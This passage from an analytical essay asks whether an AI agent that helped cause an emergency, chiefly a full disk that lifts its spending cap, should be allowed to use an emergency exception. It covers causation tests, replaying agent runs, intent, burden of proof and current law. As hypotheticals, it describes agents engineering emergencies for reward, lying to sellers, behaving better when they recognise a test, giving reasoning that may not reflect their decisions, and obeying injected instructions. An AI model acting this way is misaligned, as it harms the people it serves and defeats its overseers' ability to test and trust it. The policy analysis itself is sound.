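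The same problem can arise with a disk. Suppose the agent's faulty script fills it at 2 a.m., and a backup due at 3 a.m. would have filled it anyway. On the but-for test, the agent did not cause the disk to be full by morning. On Halpern's definition, an event is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the event while holding some other facts as they actually were, the outcome disappears.
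3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Here the facts fit together as follows:

- disk full = script fills it **or** backup fills it
- backup fills it = backup is due **and** script has not already filled it

The script filled the disk before the backup could. If we remove the script but hold fixed the fact that the backup did not fill the disk, the disk has room, so the script is a cause. Removing the backup leaves the disk full, so the backup is not a cause.

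This answer depends on what the investigator includes in the causal model. Halpern and Pearl wrote in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such judgements are therefore subjective. If an investigator recorded only that either the agent's script or the backup was enough to fill the disk, neither would count as a cause alone, but the two together would, and the agent would look no more responsible than the backup. A company can avoid this dispute by recording which program wrote each file.

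Omissions are harder because the definition counts too many of them as causes. An agent that ignores falling readings of free space is a cause of the full disk, since it could have cleared some space. But so are the engineer who was asleep and every other agent with permission to delete files. A ban that covers omissions needs to specify who was responsible for the disk.

Sometimes an emergency requires two failures, such as a faulty script and an engineer who had switched off the storage alarm. Each passes the but-for test, so the test treats each as fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among steps using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages how much each step adds to every combination of the others. In an artificial problem where the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third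 step almost nothing. A tribunal dividing the cost of an emergency could start from such shares. They measure effect rather than fault, though, so a careless act and a malicious one could receive the same share.

### Finding the cause by running the agent again

Reading a log is an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. Shah describes a customer service agent that gives a refund after receiving a message to ignore its rules. The agent decided on the refund one step before issuing it, but the step that issues it looks like the cause. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, the best AI judge found the responsible step only about 14 percent of the time.

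Newer models may do better, but a more basic problem remains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript is not enough to tell a cause from a coincidence. They examined how harmful instructions reached agents in a collection of safety tests. Responses from outside services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 percent of the tests they could classify used that route, so the first figure is little evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to it. Similarly, a company might find that its agent's scripts had run before 85 percent of the incidents in which a disk filled up. This would not suggest that the scripts were the cause if they ran on 85 percent of all nights.

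An investigator can learn more by returning the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue. Shah's software makes the agent repeat a decision many times and measures how often the run then ends badly. It looks for the last step at which deciding again still affects the outcome. In the storage case, a new decision at 1 a.m. might save the disk in most runs, while one at 1.50 might never save it, so the agent's last chance would fall between those times. Shah has checked the method only on artificial problems with known answers. His demonstrations also used simulated tools, since repeating a real payment would send the money twice.

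Saved files may not be enough to restore an agent exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times from identical files. The five copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The files lacked the computer's position in its stream of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched the original run. The experiment used a fixed set of actions instead of an AI model, and the final scores never changed. It shows how easily an investigator could trust a faulty copy because repeated restorations agree, but it doesn't measure how often that would lead to the wrong verdict.

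An investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that such models' outputs vary even at their least random setting, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the provider processes together. The investigator then has to compare many runs.

Suppose the agent lets the disk fill in 60 of 100 runs when a full disk lifts the cap, and in 20 of 100 when it brings no extra money. At least 40 of the 60 full disks depended on the exception. If the test conditions match the real ones, there is at least a two-in-three chance that the disk would not have filled on a given night without the exception. That might be enough in a civil court, where the usual standard is "more likely than not", but it falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Rare habits also take many runs to detect. If the rates were 3 percent and 1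 percent, an investigator would need about 800 runs under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### What can stand in for intention

Lawyers and philosophers have discussed whether necessity can apply to machines, mostly using examples of driverless cars that can't avoid a crash. Courts treat necessity as a justification for a calm choice as well as an excuse for people who panicked. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, because otherwise both would have died, and one of the judges relied on necessity. Necessity is therefore not ruled out just because an agent doesn't panic or because a car's makers decided in advance what it should hit. The driverless-car examples usually start when the crash is already unavoidable, so they don't address what should happen if the car's own driving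 caused it.

Some rules on self-created necessity depend on what the claimant intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that the concept of intent does not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Observing an agent over repeated runs can partly substitute for establishing its intent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an intention as largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. If an agent lets a disk fill up when a full disk brings money, but clears it when a full disk doesn't, it has such a disposition, whether or not it has a mind.

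O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest treating an agent as knowing whatever information it received during its task. By that standard, an agent that received the falling storage readings knew about them. Its instructions, training and written reasoning could also be evidence. They urge caution when the reasoning looks innocent, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Asking the agent to review its own conduct may not help much. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, other researchers showed models identical false claims and changed only where the claims seemed to come from. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the source seemed to be a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to be the model's own thoughts. A company would probably do better to show the agent its log as somebody else's work.

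In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Ayres and Balkin would instead replace intention with the objective standards that courts already use elsewhere. A reviewer would then ask whether a careful agent would have cleared the disk. That question is easier to answer than one about intention, but it does not distinguish a scheming agent from a careless one, even though the schemer is more likely to do it again.

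An objective standard also needs something to compare the agent with. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a worry that the standard of human care is too low for systems that ought to outperform people. One proposal would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average across people and AI systems doing the same work. If disks fill on 1 night in 200 across all operators and this agent's disk fills on 1 in 20, the agent would be unreasonable by that test. But the comparison doesn't establish what caused the emergency on any particular night.

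Fault can also be a matter of degree. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) defines blameworthiness in terms of the probabilities and values an agent uses to assess its options. Suppose the agent estimated a 90 percent chance of a full disk if it did nothing and a 10 percent chance if it cleared some files. Put simply, its blameworthiness for doing nothing is the difference, 0.8, less a discount if clearing the files would have had significant drawbacks. This number is unreliable if the evidence about the agent's estimates is weak.

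### How far back to look, and who has to prove it

The tribunals in the Argentine cases never set a limit on how far back to look for a state's contribution. A reviewer of an AI agent has the same problem, because almost any habit leads back to training. The limit should depend on the decision:

- To decide whether the cap lifts tonight, a reviewer needs the records of the current jobs.
- To decide who pays for the damage, a court may have to go back to the day the operator deployed the agent.
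- To decide whether to withdraw the model, the developer needs its training records.

An investigator who re-runs the agent to learn how the disk filled has to start from a point before it began filling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that changing what an agent remembers while leaving the damage in place shows only the effect of the memory.

The operator should have to show that it didn't contribute to the emergency, because it holds the logs and can run the tests. If missing logs counted in its favour, it would have a reason to delete them. James Crawford's similar approach to states requires them to prove that years of policy didn't contribute, but an operator has an easier task because it can run its agent again. The operator may not have access to the training records, so the developer should have to account for those.

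Someone who wants to repeat the night would need at least these records:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and the tools it could use
- everything the agent received and did, with times
- the contents of the disk at regular intervals, and which program wrote each file
- the position of any random number stream
- when the cap lifted, and what the agent bought afterwards

The company has to keep all of this where the agent can't change it. It also has to keep a copy of the model, because retraining the agent right after an incident makes sense for safety but replaces the version that investigators need to test.

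### The four rules applied to a full disk

The four rules that criminal lawyers use for people can apply to the storage case if spending above the cap is treated as the offence and the emergency exception as the defence. The table shows the result for each of the three ways the disk could have filled.

| Rule | Faulty clean-up script | Agent sees the disk filling and does nothing | Habit from training |
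|---|---|---|---|
| Any contribution bars the exception | Cap stays | Cap stays, if omissions count | Cap stays |
| Fault bars the exception | Cap stays if a careful agent would have tested the script | Cap stays if the disk was the agent's job | Cap stays on an objective standard; otherwise it depends on proof of a guilty mind |
| Fault must match the offence | Cap lifts, because careless coding is not deliberate overspending | Cap lifts if the agent was careless; the Model Penal Code's wording does not cover an agent that held back to get the money | Cap lifts, unless the rule treats the habit as intentional and covers deliberate creation |
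| Exception allowed, earlier conduct penalised | Cap lifts; the operator answers for any carelessness | Cap lifts; the penalty is heavier if the agent held back to get the money | Cap lifts; the developer retrains the agent, and the penalty depends on whether repeated runs can prove intention |

Software could apply the any-contribution rule within seconds, because the only evidence required is the record of which program filled the disk. The other three rules require judgements that take longer than the agent can wait. The four rules also give the most varied results for the habit from training, where the agent may have had no plan but would do the same thing again.

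### A patient who depends on the disk

Suppose the disk also holds a hospital's scans, and a cancer patient needs a radiotherapy plan by 8 a.m. The calculation takes three hours and needs free space, so it has to start by 5 a.m. By 2 a.m. the agent's script has filled the disk. Under a flat ban, the agent doesn't get the money, and the patient misses treatment because of something the agent did.

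The argument for still refusing emergency authority to an agent that caused a real emergency is that agents, and the people who train them, learn that they gain nothing by causing one. But a patient endangered by the emergency can't influence either of them. The same objection applies to stopping an arsonist from building a firebreak, since the town would burn to teach the arsonist a lesson. If anything, an operator who caused the danger has a stronger duty to deal with it.

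The company could instead have a person take over. If an engineer answers the phone within 20 minutes, they have plenty of time to buy just enough storage for the calculation and leave the cap on everything else. This also removes most of the agent's incentive to let the disk fill. In the earlier figures, the agent gave up 35 jobs while the disk filled and made up for them only because the cap was lifted. If the cap stays, the agent loses those jobs even if nobody traces the cause.

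Human direction works less well when nobody answers, or when a tired engineer approves whatever the agent asks for. The company could then let the agent use the exception and penalize it afterwards for causing the emergency, as Robinson's split rule would. The patient would get the plan, but the agent would still do better by letting disks fill unless the penalty went well beyond taking back the extra jobs.

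A better fallback is a small exception. If no engineer answers by 4.30, the software could buy a fixed amount of storage, reserve it for the hospital's calculation and start an investigation. The patient needs the disk space but not the agent's extra jobs. Keeping the exception small also guards against the agent creating emergencies. If a patient in danger always lifted the whole cap, an agent trained to finish jobs could learn to keep patients' files on the disk closest to full.

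Penalties imposed afterwards can hurt the patient too. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people should be able to cancel a bad contract if a lawless agent misled them into it. If the agent had obtained the storage by lying to the seller, cancelling the sale would take the storage away from the patient. The seller should get compensation instead, at least until the treatment is over.

### Whether anyone could enforce the ban

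A company that investigates its own agent has advantages that the courts judging Yoon and Argentina did not. It can decide in advance to record everything the agent does, whereas investigators in Seoul relied on notes that happened to survive on a phone. It can also rerun the agent from 1 a.m. a thousand times under different conditions. No court could rerun Argentina's 1990s with a smaller deficit. If the company finds a bad habit, the developer may be able to train it out of every copy, a kind of correction that prison seldom provides, and the operator can stop using the agent until then.

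Enforcement could also begin before any emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should have to reach a minimum score on tests of whether they follow the law before being deployed. Such tests could include scenarios in which the agent can influence the trigger for emergency powers. Nobody would have to reconstruct the events of a real emergency, but a capable agent might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

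Enforcement becomes harder in practice as runs get longer and involve more agents. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges become less accurate as records get longer. It proposes a filter that first picks out abnormal runs and then passes on the relevant evidence. The filter improved accuracy by 11.2 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 percent for identifying the responsible step, which are useful but modest gains.

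Agents also inherit problems from earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each task started from a correct version and 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier tasks. According to the study, 48 percent of the later failures came from what the agents had inherited. When many agents share a disk, the agent that caused an emergency may have finished its work days earlier. If that agent belonged to another company, the operator may never see its log.

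An AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace, so a penalty changes its behavior only through training or through the people who pay it. Some participants in the workshop on law-following AI thought that rules adapted from corporate liability could give private companies enough reason to be careful. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability makes AI safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. If a company with well-tested agents pays the same premium as a careless one, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to test them. Insurance does not seem to have improved companies' computer security much.

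The case for enforcement is strongest when one company runs the agent, keeps the records and can promptly repeat the test. It is much weaker in a lawsuit years later, when several companies hold parts of the log and the developer has retired the model. Enforcement against government agencies is harder still because legal immunities often protect them from claims, so for agencies O'Keefe and colleagues put more weight on tests before deployment.

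### What the law requires now

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule as Assembly Bill 316 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

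If the hospital's patient sued in California, the operator could not simply blame its agent. But the statute leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The operator could argue that nobody could have foreseen the trained habit. It could also plead necessity where California law allows, and the ordinary rules about self-created necessity would apply to the company. The statute does not affect the agent's spending cap, which is a private rule.

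The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but the EU postponed that requirement in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. An ordinary data-processing agent may fall outside both groups. Even a system that keeps the required logs may not save everything an investigator needs to rerun it.

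Some proposals would judge an AI system's conduct more directly. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for injuries to third parties when the model's conduct would have been negligence or an intentional tort if a person had done the same. A court applying such a law might have to decide whether a person in the model's place could plead necessity, and whether causing the emergency would defeat the plea. Under a draft EU code of practice, developers were to consider "lawlessness" as a tendency that might make a model dangerous.

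Developers' rules are mostly more general. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2023 version of Claude's constitution, which steered the model away from illegal activity, and a February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which told models to comply with applicable laws. Under such a rule, a model would be subject to a ban on self-created necessity only where the applicable law contains one. The rule would not cover a company's spending cap, which is not a law. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that agents should probably be allowed to knowingly risk breaking the law in some cases. Developers who allow such exceptions will need a rule for agents that cause the emergency themselves.

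None of these statutes, proposals or quoted rules specifically addresses that situation. Some companies may already have such a condition in their internal access policies, which outsiders seldom see. A company that wanted one could start with one sentence: if an agent's own operator contributed to the emergency, the agent may do only what is needed to protect other people, and a person must approve anything more.
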